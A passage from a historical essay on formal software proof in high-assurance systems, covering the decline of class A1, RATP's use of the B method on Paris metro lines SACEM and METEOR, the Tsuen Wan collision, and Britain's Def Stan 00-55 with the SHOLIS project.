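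Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher whose statement also appears in Neumann, uses the example of an online shop. Customers connect over the open internet, so the web server must run as unclassified, but it has to read their credit card numbers from a protected database. Either every customer gets a separate label, or trusted programs must repeatedly carry data past the labels. Bellovin once tried to build such a system at AT&T and gave up because it needed guards everywhere and he had no assurance that they would be correct. The Standard Mail Guard illustrates his point.

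Class A1 may have failed because the proofs did not deliver security, because customers were too careless to pay for it, or because the authorities chose the wrong policy to prove. Lipner mostly criticizes the policy, while Schell and his colleagues mostly defend the proofs, so both could be right.

These explanations can also reinforce each other, because a slow method can itself cause the lack of demand. Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023) report that a common reason for avoiding high assurance in mass-market software is its opportunity cost. A company that takes time to prove properties of its software falls behind in a market where products change quickly, newcomers can enter for almost nothing, and sellers face no liability.

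The price of the formal work looks like the weakest explanation. The Anderson panel had estimated that the Air Force lost $100 million a year by not having a multilevel system. LOCK and the first version of the guard together cost about $32 million. Even allowing for the guesswork in the panel's figure, LOCK would have been cheap for a government that had those losses and could have used it to avoid them. That suggests the customers either didn't have the losses or didn't think the product would prevent them.

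Better evidence would come from customers who insisted on A1, paid for it and gave no waivers. If the method was sound and only demand was missing, most of their suppliers should have delivered usable systems. Two cases roughly fit. Blacker passed seven years after work on it began. LOCK, which also had government money, ended without an evaluation, and its system crashed too often to use. Two cases with opposite results can't settle much, and the C2 policy doesn't help, because it required something manufacturers were mostly doing already.

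Another useful test would also give the same skilled attackers equal time with, and full access to, an A1 system and a C2 system that do similar jobs. If they could move secret data to an unclassified user about as easily on each, the method would have failed, regardless of what customers wanted. If the A1 system resisted the attacks and customers still refused it at a similar price, the problem would be the policy or missing features.

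One could separate those by offering the same kernel with a policy that suits commercial work. Secure Computing did something like this in late 1994, when it announced Sidewinder, a commercial firewall that used LOCK's *type enforcement*, in which a fixed table lists what each group of programs may do with each type of data. So LOCK's design could reach the commercial market once it did a job that companies wanted done. But Smith gives no sales figures and doesn't describe any formal proofs for Sidewinder, so its launch is weak evidence about whether anyone would pay for such proofs. Digital's kernel would be better for such experiments, since it ran ordinary software and its developers relied on it every day, but Lipner believes that its code and detailed design documents are long gone.

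## How the Paris metro came to require software proof, 1989 to 1998

As American manufacturers were abandoning class A1, RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, began to require code proofs, which the Orange Book had treated as out of reach. RATP wanted software that would keep trains from colliding.

The interest of RATP, the Paris metro's operator, in proof began on line A of the RER, an express railway across Paris that had more passengers than it could carry. Trains ran two and a half minutes apart, and their drivers obeyed signals beside the track. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, calculated that computers could cut the interval to two minutes, which would raise capacity by 25% and save them from building another line. They commissioned SACEM, a system in which a computer on each train compares the train's speed with the safe speed for its position and applies the emergency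 brake if the driver goes too fast.

SACEM was the first French railway system to give software a safety-critical role. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994) explain in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* that this was difficult because engineers had fully mastered the safety procedures for relays and electronics but had nothing similar for programs. SACEM went into service in August 1988 with the old interval between trains, and trains began running two minutes apart in May 1989.

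### Proving SACEM after the code was written

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports interviews with the people responsible. GEC Alsthom led the consortium that built SACEM. Pierre Chapront, a technical director there, worried that nobody could test so much new software exhaustively. Around 1980 he came across the work of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare.

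Hoare's method attaches two statements to each procedure in a program, a precondition and a postcondition. Someone proves that if the precondition is true when the procedure starts, the postcondition will be true when it ends. GEC Alsthom's staff wrote these statements by hand. The consortium proved 132 procedures and relied on tests for many others. The company found the method very cumbersome, but it exposed bugs, some of them dangerous.

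A proof can miss an error if the person doing it copies the postconditions from the code. Suppose a procedure should subtract 50 metres from a position, but the programmer typed 5. If that person reads the code and writes the postcondition "the result is the position minus 5", the proof succeeds despite the error. RATP worried about this kind of copying, and the authorities asked for a further check of the postconditions.

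A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, therefore wrote a new specification, working down from the design. They used B, a method that Jean-Raymond Abrial was then developing. Once the specification was detailed enough, they derived postconditions from it, compared these with the earlier ones, and found 15 to 20 differences.

RATP's account differs slightly. Bonvoisin (2016), who was head of RATP's safety and reliability division, writes in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that trial runs on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had supposedly finished, and that experts then used proof to fix bugs the tests had missed. Bonvoisin (2017), in slides also called *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports about 20 unsafe scenarios, while Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report more than ten. All these counts may refer to the same discrepancies.

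The two accounts also differ on who wanted proof. Bonvoisin credits RATP's experts, but according to the 1992 interviews, the supplier had chosen proof and RATP was somewhat sceptical at first. The interviews are probably more reliable, because they took place only three years after SACEM reached full service and a RATP official took part. Both accounts could be true if GEC Alsthom began the proofs and RATP's alarm at the trial runs led to the second round.

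The formal work was very expensive. Craigen and colleagues report that it took 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours a line. Young and McHugh estimated two to six lines a day, which is several times faster. (RATP's later presentations put SACEM's application software at about 60,000 lines, against 15,000 in the survey, so the work may have taken fewer hours per line.) The whole project took 315,000 hours, and GEC Alsthom reported no savings on testing. Still, the cost was easy to accept compared with the price of a new railway under Paris.

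### From specification to program in the B method

SACEM's engineers concluded that they should have written the specification first and derived the program from it. Abrial had designed B for this purpose. He had earlier begun Z, a language for specifying what a system does, at Oxford, and he wanted a method that would continue from the specification to an implementation.

A simplified train control system shows how B works. Positions along the track are whole numbers of metres, counted in the direction of travel. A train requests permission to go as far as some position, and the system sets a limit that the train may not pass. The limit must always be at least 50 metres short of the nearest obstacle.

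The designer starts with an *abstract machine*, a module made up of variables, an invariant and operations:

- **Variables:** limit, obstacle
- **Invariant:** limit ≤ obstacle − 50
- **Operation** set_limit(request): limit := min(request, obstacle − 50)

The invariant is the condition that must hold in every state of the system. The operation sets the limit to the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. If the obstacle is at 1,000 metres, the operation reduces a train's requested limit of 980 metres to 950 but leaves a requested limit of 600 metres unchanged.

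A tool then generates the proof obligations. For set_limit, it takes the invariant and replaces "limit" with the new value:

limit ≤ obstacle − 50 ⇒ min(request, obstacle − 50) ≤ obstacle − 50

The smaller of two numbers can't be greater than either of them, so the right-hand side is true for every request and every obstacle position. If the designer had typed "max" by mistake, the obligation would be false for a request of 980, so nobody could prove it. Designers using B usually find errors when they can't prove an obligation.

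A complete machine also needs starting values that satisfy the invariant and an operation that updates the obstacle. If a new obstacle appears at 800 metres while the limit is 950, that operation must move the limit back in the same step, or its proof obligation will fail.

Next comes *refinement*, in which the designer replaces the abstract description with something closer to a program. Here "min" becomes a choice between two assignments:

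if request ≤ obstacle − 50 then limit := request else limit := obstacle − 50

This step requires its own proof that the new version does what the old one did. In the first branch, the request is less than or equal to obstacle − 50, so min(request, obstacle − 50) is the request. In the second branch, obstacle − 50 is smaller, so the minimum is obstacle − 50. Both branches therefore agree with the abstract operation.

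Real modules may go through several refinements. For example, a mathematical set might become a list. Adding an item that is already in a set has no effect, so the refined operation must first check whether the item is in the list. An abstract operation may also perform two actions without fixing their order, which a refinement then chooses. The last refinement, the *implementation*, is still a mathematical text, but it uses only constructs that a tool can translate directly into a programming language, in this case Ada. GEC Alsthom's version ruled out pointers, memory allocated while the program runs and floating-point numbers.

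The result is a code proof, but it ends at the last B text, so the translator and the Ada compiler remain in the trusted computing base. Refinement would have caught the signed byte in the file server, because the stored label would no longer have matched the one in the specification.

But nothing in the example proves that the obstacle is where the variable puts it. If a sensor reports 1,000 metres and the back of a stopped train is at 900, the system may set the limit at 950, which allows the approaching train to run into the stopped one even though every proof is still valid. The invariant also doesn't cover whether the train's brakes can stop it before the limit.

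A specification can be safe but useless. An operation that never changed the limit would preserve the invariant, but no train would move. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) mentions an automatic metro pilot that could not stop a train at a platform because of an error in its specification. Lecomte works for ClearSy, the company that maintains the main B tool, so he had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Because specifications can be wrong in this way, Dehbonei and Mejia still considered tests against the customer's requirements necessary, though they thought proof made tests of individual procedures redundant.

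### How RATP imposed B on METEOR

RATP's next big project was METEOR, the city's first driverless metro, which opened in October 1998 and is now line 14. It would carry both automatic trains and trains with drivers. The software controlled movement, stopping, and the doors of both trains and platforms, and the automatic trains had no driver to correct a mistake.

Sensors along the line detected trains, and the trains transmitted their own positions. Trackside computers combined this data into a map of which short stretches of track might be occupied. They then sent each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass, and an onboard computer had to keep the train short of it. The limit in the worked example is a very simple version of this target.

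In 1995, RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B. Since 1993 it had been paying to turn a tool that GEC Alsthom had developed for its own projects into a commercial product, Atelier B. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) puts the programme's cost at €3 million over five years, which RATP shared with SNCF and INRETS, a state transport research institute.

Proofs mean little if the prover accepts false arguments, so RATP also had to satisfy itself that the prover was sound. Lecomte describes several layers of checks. Outside experts examined the prover. Engineers built a second prover, of a different design, to check the first one's mathematical rules, and a committee proved by hand the rules the second prover couldn't handle. The engineers then wrote a third, very small prover to check the second. Atelier B itself had not been developed formally, so these checks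 made a wrong proof unlikely but not impossible.

The best figures for the finished software are in Abrial's *Formal Methods* and in Boulanger and Gallardo's *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (2000), which describes RATP's own checks.

| METEOR's safety software | Figure |
|---|---|
| B components | 1,150 |
| Lines of B | about 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 |
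| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% |
| Proved with human guidance | 8.1% |
| Estimated effort on the guided proofs | 7.1 person-months |

(Some accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada. Boulanger and Gallardo explain that this total includes data about the track and trains.)

The last figure is much smaller than SACEM's 120,000 hours, but the two measure different things. Abrial assumed that a person completes 15 guided proofs a day, so the guided share of about 2,250 proofs would take 150 working days. His figure excludes the time engineers spent writing the specification, refining it, and changing it when an obligation turned out to be false. It also excludes RATP's checks and the tool. Matra used B for the safety-critical third of the software and ordinary methods for the rest.

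Matra dropped unit tests, which check each procedure separately, but kept tests of the system's functions. According to Abrial, all the functional tests succeeded. Behm, Benoit and colleagues report in *Météor* (1999) that the experience convinced Matra of B's advantages for large industrial projects.

RATP did not consider the proofs sufficient. Its policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. Its engineers built 23 models of their own from the specifications, listed situations that must never arise, such as a train passing its target, and ran more than 5,000 tests on real equipment connected to a simulator. They also used the models to check whether each test result was correct.

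This second validation produced 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Lecomte writes that nobody detected a bug after the proofs, either in functional validation or in tests on the line. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless many of the anomalies came from versions whose proofs weren't finished, or Lecomte counts only departures from the specification as bugs. Boulanger and Gallardo don't break the 110 down by cause. Errors in the specification seem a likely source of many of them, since a program proved to match a faulty specification has the same faults. RATP had all the safety-critical anomalies corrected before the final release.

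The track data had to be checked separately. Matra had kept the data apart from the code, so the proofs applied to any line whose layout met certain stated assumptions, and someone had to show that line 14's data met them. RATP wrote a tool that reconstructed the original description of the track from the data loaded into each computer and compared it with the source. The comparison alone turned up many errors. An error in these data could have the same effect as the false obstacle position in the example.

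### Guarding against hardware faults

The proofs also assume that the processor executes the program correctly, but electrical interference or a failing memory chip can change a number while the train is running. METEOR therefore used a *Vital Coded Processor* ("vital" is the railway term for safety-critical), and SACEM had used an earlier version. This design detects almost all faults by running one ordinary processor on encoded data, rather than by comparing the results of two or three computers.

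In a simplified version, the program stores each number as 97 times its value plus the variable's signature. A position of 5 with signature 3 becomes 488, and a distance of 7 with signature 11 becomes 690. Their sum is 1,178, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 97. This equals the sum of the two signatures, so a checker is set in advance to test for 14.

If interference flips one bit of the result, the sum changes by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 97, so the remainder is wrong. If the processor mistakenly adds the position to itself, it gets 976, whose remainder is 6. In either case the checker withholds permission to run and the train brakes. The actual scheme uses far larger constants, so a random fault is very unlikely to leave the right remainder. It also adds a time stamp, which lets the checker detect results left over from an earlier cycle.

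The coded processor complements the proofs by detecting faults in the program's execution. It does not detect mistakes in the program itself. If someone had typed "max" for "min" in the example, all the signatures would still have been correct.

### Why a single buyer succeeded

Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues conclude in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), based on 25 years at ClearSy, that companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods make some job about ten times faster. They list METEOR as a case of a customer requirement; no standard obliged Matra to use proof.

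RATP's position differed from that of an American agency buying a computer from the evaluated list. RATP commissioned the trains, would operate them for decades, and was responsible for certifying their safety, though outside experts also reviewed SACEM. RATP would also bear most of the consequences of a collision and get most of the benefits of running trains closer together. By contrast, the manufacturer of an A1 system had to recover the cost of proof from many buyers, most of whom didn't want it.

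The property to be proved was also the one the customer cared about. Keeping a train from passing its target is close to the whole purpose of a train protection system, whereas the "no write down" rule hindered the people it was meant to benefit. A new metro line takes years to build anyway, so the time spent on proofs did not cause the supplier to lose the market to a faster competitor.

RATP's in-house experts mattered because a buyer that can't read a formal specification has to trust whatever the supplier delivers. RATP had trained ten people to supervise such projects by the time of SACEM, and it set up a laboratory to assess safety software in the late 1980s. According to Lecomte, it eventually had almost more people checking the METEOR development than Matra had engineers producing the software. The laboratory still had 25 staff in 2019. RATP could also turn one supplier's private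 tool into one its rival could use, which GEC Alsthom had little reason to do by itself.

RATP shares the credit with GEC Alsthom, which chose proof for SACEM before its customer believed in it and later used B on other projects because it thought the method paid for itself. The company fully proved the software of a train protection system for Calcutta, about 3,000 lines, but gave up part of the proof on a larger speed control system for SNCF to meet its deadlines. A supplier acting on its own could decide that a deadline mattered more than complete proof. On METEOR, by contrast, Matra proved all 27,800 obligations.

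The task suited the method too. Each safety program on line 14 was a single sequence of steps that ran to the end every 350 milliseconds without interruption. B couldn't describe interacting programs that run at the same time, and it couldn't deal with timing. Engineers on SACEM had to check the timing by simulation. RATP's proofs also didn't have to defeat an intelligent attacker, so a determined buyer of a multilevel operating system would have had a harder problem.

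The arrangement was also fragile. Lecomte writes that one man at RATP initially decided to fund the tool. When RATP began renewing its other lines in the early 2000s, only two suppliers used B, and European public procurement rules required fair competition. RATP could not insist on B, so it asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity". Blanc and Ordioni report that it had to remove even that clause. RATP responded by giving proof tools to suppliers that developed their software in other ways, and from 2010 its own engineers proved properties of the finished programs.

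## The service record of proved railway software since 1998

METEOR's proved software ran line 14 for a little over 25 years, and the people who bought, built and supported it report no dangerous fault in that time. Bonvoisin, of RATP's safety division, wrote in 2016 that it had needed no modification since the line opened. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) says that it was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it. RATP had extended the line twice by then, so the data describing the track must have changed, but Matra had kept those data separate from the program.

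The original software was retired in 2024. *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*, published by Siemens Mobility, dates the new system's first passenger service to 26 February. Siemens, which had taken over Matra's transport business, promised to raise the line's capacity from 30,000 to 40,000 passengers an hour in each direction. RATP also wanted the line to be twice as long, so the replacement isn't a sign that anything was wrong with the original software.

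Four months later, CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) said that the line's control software, "initially developed using the B formal method", continued to guarantee safety. That may be true of any code Siemens carried over, since Lecomte says the company reuses its B models where it can. But the original program was no longer running, so the claim adds nothing to its record.

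### Who has checked the claim

RATP chose B and paid for the tool, Siemens sells the trains' control systems, and ClearSy sells Atelier B. All three benefit from line 14's reputation, and no outsider appears to have published an audit of the software's faults. COFRAC, the French accreditation body, accredited RATP's validation laboratory in 1999, but it assessed the laboratory's procedures, not the software. The state safety service for metros publishes yearly accident statistics. *Rapport annuel 2023* (Fasquel, Passelaigue and Trovero, 2024) says that the operators supply the information behind them.

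A collision on a busy metro line would be very hard to hide, so the claim that line 14 had none is believable without an audit. But if a bug sometimes stopped a train unnecessarily and staff learned to work around it, only RATP and its supplier might know. They would also have a reason not to fix it, because changing safety-critical software means validating it again. So even if the software was never modified, it may still have had bugs.

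Boulanger and Gallardo state in their paper that RATP's team found the 110 anomalies from its second validation of METEOR during development, while Matra was still doing its own validation. The anomalies were in three versions of three applications, probably the programs for the trains, for the sections of track and for the line as a whole. Boulanger lists the anomalies in his slides on METEOR but doesn't say when RATP found them, so the slides seem at first to contradict even the weaker claim.

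The anomalies predate the released software, so they don't conflict with its clean record in service. But they show that "version 1.0" wasn't the first version tested. ClearSy quotes a more careful assessment from Claude Hennebert of RATP, who said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

### What 25 clean years can support

According to Boulanger's slides, line 14 had 19 trains. If each ran for 15 hours a day, the fleet ran about 104,000 hours a year, or 2.6 million hours by February 2024. Dividing three by that total gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours.

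That is well short of what the safety standards require. Lecomte gives the requirement at SIL3, the second-strictest level, as less than one failure in ten million hours. Line 14 would need to have run for almost 290 years to support that figure, and SIL4 is ten times stricter. The estimate of hours is crude because the fleet changed over the years, but doubling it would make little difference.

A worldwide fleet could provide much more evidence. Siemens Mobility (2024) counts 4,351 trains on 96 metro lines with its radio-based control systems. On the same assumption of 15 hours a day, they run for about 24 million hours a year. They could support the SIL3 figure after 15 months without a dangerous failure and the SIL4 figure after about 13 years. But Siemens doesn't report how many of those trains use software derived through B or how many failures have occurred, and the software varies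 from line to line. The trains have probably run enough hours to test the claim, but the published figures are too incomplete to do so.

No metro relied on proofs alone, so this service record also reflects other precautions. Line 14, for example, had the coded processor and RATP's second validation as well.

### Where B has spread

Siemens and Alstom are the two large suppliers that use B. In 2007 Lecomte put their combined share of the world metro market at 80%, but that share includes products that were not developed with B. CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) states that B was used for the emergency braking of more than 30% of the world's automatic metros. The company gives no list of lines to support this figure.

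The list of systems described by name is much shorter. The table draws on Lecomte, on ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, and on Essamé and Dollé (2006), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, an account of the Canarsie project.

| System after line 14 | Supplier | Use of B |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Canarsie line | Siemens | Train control, derived from line 14's |
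| Paris line 1 | Siemens | Train control, derived from line 14's |
| Charles de Gaulle airport shuttle | Siemens, with ClearSy | Automatic pilot of 150,000 lines of code |
| Platform doors, Paris line 13 (trial) | ClearSy | Door controller, from 3,500 lines of B |
| Platform doors, Paris line 1 | ClearSy | Door controller for 26 stations and 52 trains |
| U400 train control, on about 100 lines | Alstom | Large-scale analysis of the system |

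Alstom's system, in the last row, is in use on about 100 lines, but ter Beek and colleagues say only that B was used to analyse it. Such an analysis does not mean that all the system's code was derived through proved steps.

Siemens has also made the method less laborious. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language*, a set of slides on the airport shuttle, describes how the company's tools automate much of the refinement while proof still covers the whole step from abstract model to implementation.

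The line 13 doors are the best documented of these projects. RATP wanted doors along the platform edge to stop people falling onto the track, but it couldn't modify the trains, so the controller had to detect from platform sensors when a train had stopped and opened its doors. A team of four produced about 1,000 proof obligations. The prover proved 90% of them automatically, and the rest took two days.

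Certification limited the use of proof in this case. ClearSy ran the program on a Siemens industrial controller that already had a SIL3 certificate, which required programmers to enter the code by hand through a graphical interface. ClearSy therefore couldn't use an automatic translator and had to test the program in the usual way. The doors then served about 96,000 trains in eight months without a fault. By the zero-failure rule, that supports an upper limit on the fault rate of about one in 32,000 trains. This is enough evidence to check the target of doors opening 9,999 times out of 10,000, but far too little to check the safety target.

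Outside this group of projects, formal methods are less common than their reputation suggests. Ter Beek and colleagues write that they still aren't used throughout the railway industry, even though railways have supplied most of the success stories and the standards highly recommend them. Large interlocking systems, which set points and signals so that two trains never get conflicting routes, have been hard to verify even though their rules are simple logical formulas. Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states to check, so researchers in the late 1990s could handle only parts of a large station. Stronger tools have since helped. The survey literature is also biased towards successes, because companies that try a formal method and give up rarely write a paper about it.

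### Proving other people's software

When procurement rules stopped RATP from requiring the B method, it began to prove software that suppliers had written without it. It first gave a commercial proof tool to Ansaldo for the trackside computers of line 3, and to Thales for the interlocking of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. From 2010, its own engineers used a method called PERF on the onboard computers of line 5 and the train control system of line 13.

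PERF starts from the finished program. Suppose a supplier had written the limit calculation from the previous section by hand and typed "max" instead of "min". The engineers translate the program into a mathematical model, state the safety property (the limit must stay at least 50 metres short of the obstacle) and add their assumptions about the inputs. The tool searches for a case that breaks the property. It finds one with an obstacle at 1,000 metres and a request for 980, and the engineers can trace the error from there. If no such case exists, the tool tries to prove the property by induction, cycle by cycle.

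Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP used PERF, it revealed unsafe bugs that the normal validation had missed, in time to fix them before the systems opened. The first use cost about as much as conventional validation, because the engineers had to adapt the tools to each supplier's way of working. After that, proof made it much cheaper to recheck a changed program. Overall, RATP found that replacing validation tests with proof cut the validation work by roughly 25%.

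I̶n many ways this is better evidence for proof than line 14's clean record.

The programs had already passed their suppliers' tests, so proof found dangerous errors that careful testing had missed. But RATP invented the method and is the only source for the result. Bonvoisin doesn't say how many bugs there were, what they did, or how likely any of them was to cause an accident.

### Checking the data and the whole railway

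A proved program can still cause a collision if someone gives it a wrong map of the track. RATP had written separate data-checking tools for SACEM and METEOR, but these became hard to maintain. It replaced them with a general tool, OVADO, which it redesigned in 2009 and has used on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. Engineers write each rule in B notation, for example that every stretch of track connects properly to the next, and OVADO checks it against all the data. The list of track sections is finite, so a computer can go through them one by one without an ingenious proof.

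When Boulanger and Gallardo checked METEOR's data against rules, some violations revealed real problems, but others came from acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

Neither kind of check covers the earlier case of a sensor that reports an obstacle at 1,000 metres when a train is standing at 900. Covering it requires reasoning about the sensors, brakes, radio messages and staff procedures together. ClearSy did this for New York's Flushing line with Event-B, a relative of B meant for describing events in a whole system rather than producing code. The engineers start from a requirement such as "no two trains collide" and work out what each part of the railway must guarantee for it to hold.

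RATP began a similar project in April 2016 for Octys, its own train control system. Octys lets one supplier's onboard computer work with another's trackside equipment, so a dangerous gap can remain between the two even when each supplier meets its own specification. Bonvoisin, writing only months after the project began, does not report any errors found there or in New York. Such work can find dangerous behaviour in a system, as ClearSy did on line 13 when it modelled the doors and their controller together before writing any software. Bonvoisin considers safety-critical software "almost" mastered, but says this is far from true of whole systems.

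### The Tsuen Wan collision

Early on 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a drill for a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan line. The crash injured one driver and closed part of the line for two days. Railway Technology, a trade publication, identifies the system as Thales's SelTrac. Thales wasn't one of the two suppliers that used the B method in the early 2000s, so SelTrac was probably not developed with it. However, Alstom, Thales's partner in the Hong Kong contract, did use B.

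Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, EMSD (2019), attributed the collision to a programming error that the contractor had introduced while correcting the software. The line had a main computer for tracking trains and setting their limits, and standby computers to take over if it failed. When a standby took over, the error left it without the data for the crossover, the piece of track that connects the two lines at Central. The protection system therefore couldn't stop two trains from entering the crossover together, according to the government's summary, *Train collision probe completed* (2019).

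Site tests did not find this, although they ran for more than two years and ended in February 2019, according to *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report, from EMSD* (Tang, 2019), a blog post that reproduces the regulator's text. Denise Tsang of the *South China Morning Post* reports that the metro operator, MTR, traced the accident to three errors Thales made in a 2017 software change.

Proof might well have caught the error. A designer using B could write an invariant requiring whichever computer is in charge to hold the data for every crossover. Switching to a standby would then have its own proof obligation, which nobody could prove if the standby lacked any of that data. The proof would also have to be redone after the 2017 change, which introduced the error. But proof would catch the error only if someone included the switchover in the model. Thales knew how to do this kind of work. *Safety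 demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014) describes how Thales and RATP proved the safety of a Paris interlocking both in normal running and when parts of the system had failed.

The Tsuen Wan failure does not show that systems developed without B are more dangerous. The line gets attention because it failed, while other systems developed without B may have run for years without trouble, and nobody has published failure rates for systems with and without B. The Hong Kong error also appeared in a drill before the system opened, so the fair comparison is with METEOR before it opened, when its software also had anomalies.

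The buyers were also very different. RATP had its own specialists repeat the supplier's validation with other methods, whereas, according to Tsang, EMSD warned MTR against relying too heavily on its contractor. A buyer like RATP might have caught the crossover error without any proof, while a buyer that left everything to its supplier might have accepted a faulty specification written in B. The PERF results are less affected by differences between buyers, because the suppliers' tests and RATP's proofs covered the same programs.

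The error's main effect on MTR was delay. In November 2022, RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported that the new system would open in 2025 at the earliest, because the contractor's corrections were more complex and slower than planned.

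## Britain's military standard that demanded proof, 1991 to 2005

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried to require proof from a whole industry, whereas RATP had required it on its own projects. In April 1991 the ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 on software, together with 00-56. The software standard, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991), covered all defence software designated safety-critical. To decide which software was dangerous, engineers followed 00-56, working out what could go wrong and grading the software from SIL1 to SIL4, the most critical.

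The ministry had started work on the two standards in the early 1980s. In April 1989, shortly before the first public draft, an MP asked whether formal methods would be mandatory. The minister answered that consultation would decide how far they would be (Hansard, 1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, an early history, describes the draft's release as controversial, mostly because of the role it gave formal methods.

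*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that early drafts of Defence Standard 00–55 required a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. As written, this went further than class A1, which let developers match design to code informally. Suppliers objected that so much formality was unrealistic with the technology they had, but the ministry made formal methods compulsory anyway. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) notes that the mandate covered a large and influential part of British industry.

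### SHOLIS, the first project under the standard

King and colleagues believe that the first project completed under the 1991 standard was SHOLIS, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System, which helps a ship's crew decide whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits for that type of helicopter and raises an alarm if conditions exceed them. The critical parts had to meet SIL4 because an aircraft could be lost if the system failed to raise an alarm, or if a false alarm kept a helicopter from landing when it needed to.

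Praxis Critical Systems, a British subcontractor, wrote the software. Its engineers produced a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, and two of them then produced about 150 proofs, which filled 500 pages. They wrote the proofs mostly by hand, giving the main steps and leaving out the detailed algebra.

About 70% of the Z proofs concerned *preconditions*, the circumstances in which an operation has a valid result. Suppose a specification requires a setting to stay between 0 and 50, and requires a button press to add 1 to it. When the setting is 50, no result meets both requirements. An engineer who tries to prove that the button always works will fail on this case, and the designer must then decide what the button should do at 50.

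The programmers wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada without features that make proof difficult, such as pointers. As on SACEM, engineers attached preconditions and postconditions to the critical procedures. The tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations, of which about 3,100 concerned the system's functions and safety. The other 5,900 concerned errors such as division by zero, and they covered the whole program because a crash in a non-critical part could stop the critical part. The tools proved 6,800 obligations automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool and justified a few informally.

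The project took 19 person-years and produced about 27,000 lines of Ada, excluding comments and annotations. *The Value of Verification* (King et al., 1999), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the effort spent and the faults found in each phase. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort, calculated here for the checking phases only.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults ÷ effort |
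|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 5% | |
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, code and informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% | |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Other, mainly management and safety engineering | 8% | 32% | |

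Proof of the specification took about six person-months and found as many faults as unit testing, which took nearly five person-years.

### Why proving the specification looked so efficient

The proofs were the project's first systematic check apart from reviews, so they had the first chance to find the easy faults. But two teams had already formally reviewed the specification and missed the faults that the proofs found. While the proofs were under way, independent testers also worked through the specification to write 300 pages of test cases. With similar effort, they found four faults in the specification, while the provers found 50. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, although it is a little unfair to the testers, whose main job was to write tests.

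King and colleagues think the provers did better because proof forced them to understand the specification more deeply. Their list of 32 faults found by precondition proofs supports this. In 22 of them, the specification contradicted itself, missed a case or left out what had to happen first. In the other ten, it described the wrong behaviour or left a result unspecified. The proof could have succeeded despite these ten faults, but the prover noticed them while working on it.

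The 2.5% also excludes the effort of writing the Z specification, which Praxis says it would have written anyway. A firm that would not have written one should include that effort. With all the specification work included, the two phases found 19.5% of the faults for 7.5% of the effort. The ratio of the two percentages falls from 6.4 to 2.6, only slightly better than system validation tests. Proof still has the advantage of finding mistakes before anyone writes code based on them. On LOCK, too, proof found a large share of the relevant flaws in few hours once the specification existed.

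The case for code proof is weaker. Most of it was done after much of the unit testing, so it had fewer faults left to find, and most of those were rare errors such as overflows. It exposed one serious bug, a path through the program that broke a safety condition. Once the developers understood it, they could reproduce it on the test equipment by pressing a few buttons. The team also checked a sample of faults from unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have caught them. But tests found errors in two critical calculations that code proof couldn't have caught, because SPARK's mathematical model did not represent rounding precisely enough.

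The proofs also did not cover the whole system. One procedure's postcondition was 315 lines long, and a full postcondition for the scheduler would have been at least ten times longer. For the scheduler, the engineers therefore proved only selected properties, such as the safety conditions. The software that drove the displays and other devices had no formal specification. Many of the faults found during system validation came from the requirements or from mistakes in writing them in Z, which proof against the Z specification would not reveal.

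The team recorded only 330 faults and never analysed how serious they were. SHOLIS was also a favourable case, with one program running on one processor and experienced mathematicians to do the proofs. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools. One project like this can't establish how efficient proof usually is. But all the proofs together took about 15 person-months, which shows that the suppliers were wrong to call the standard unrealistic, at least for a system of this size.

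The paper doesn't report how SHOLIS performed at sea, because the system was still awaiting evaluation. It does report that the customer inspected none of the proofs. A separate team at Praxis reviewed them, so this mandate depended more on the supplier's own standards than RATP's did.

### Replacing prescribed proof with a safety argument

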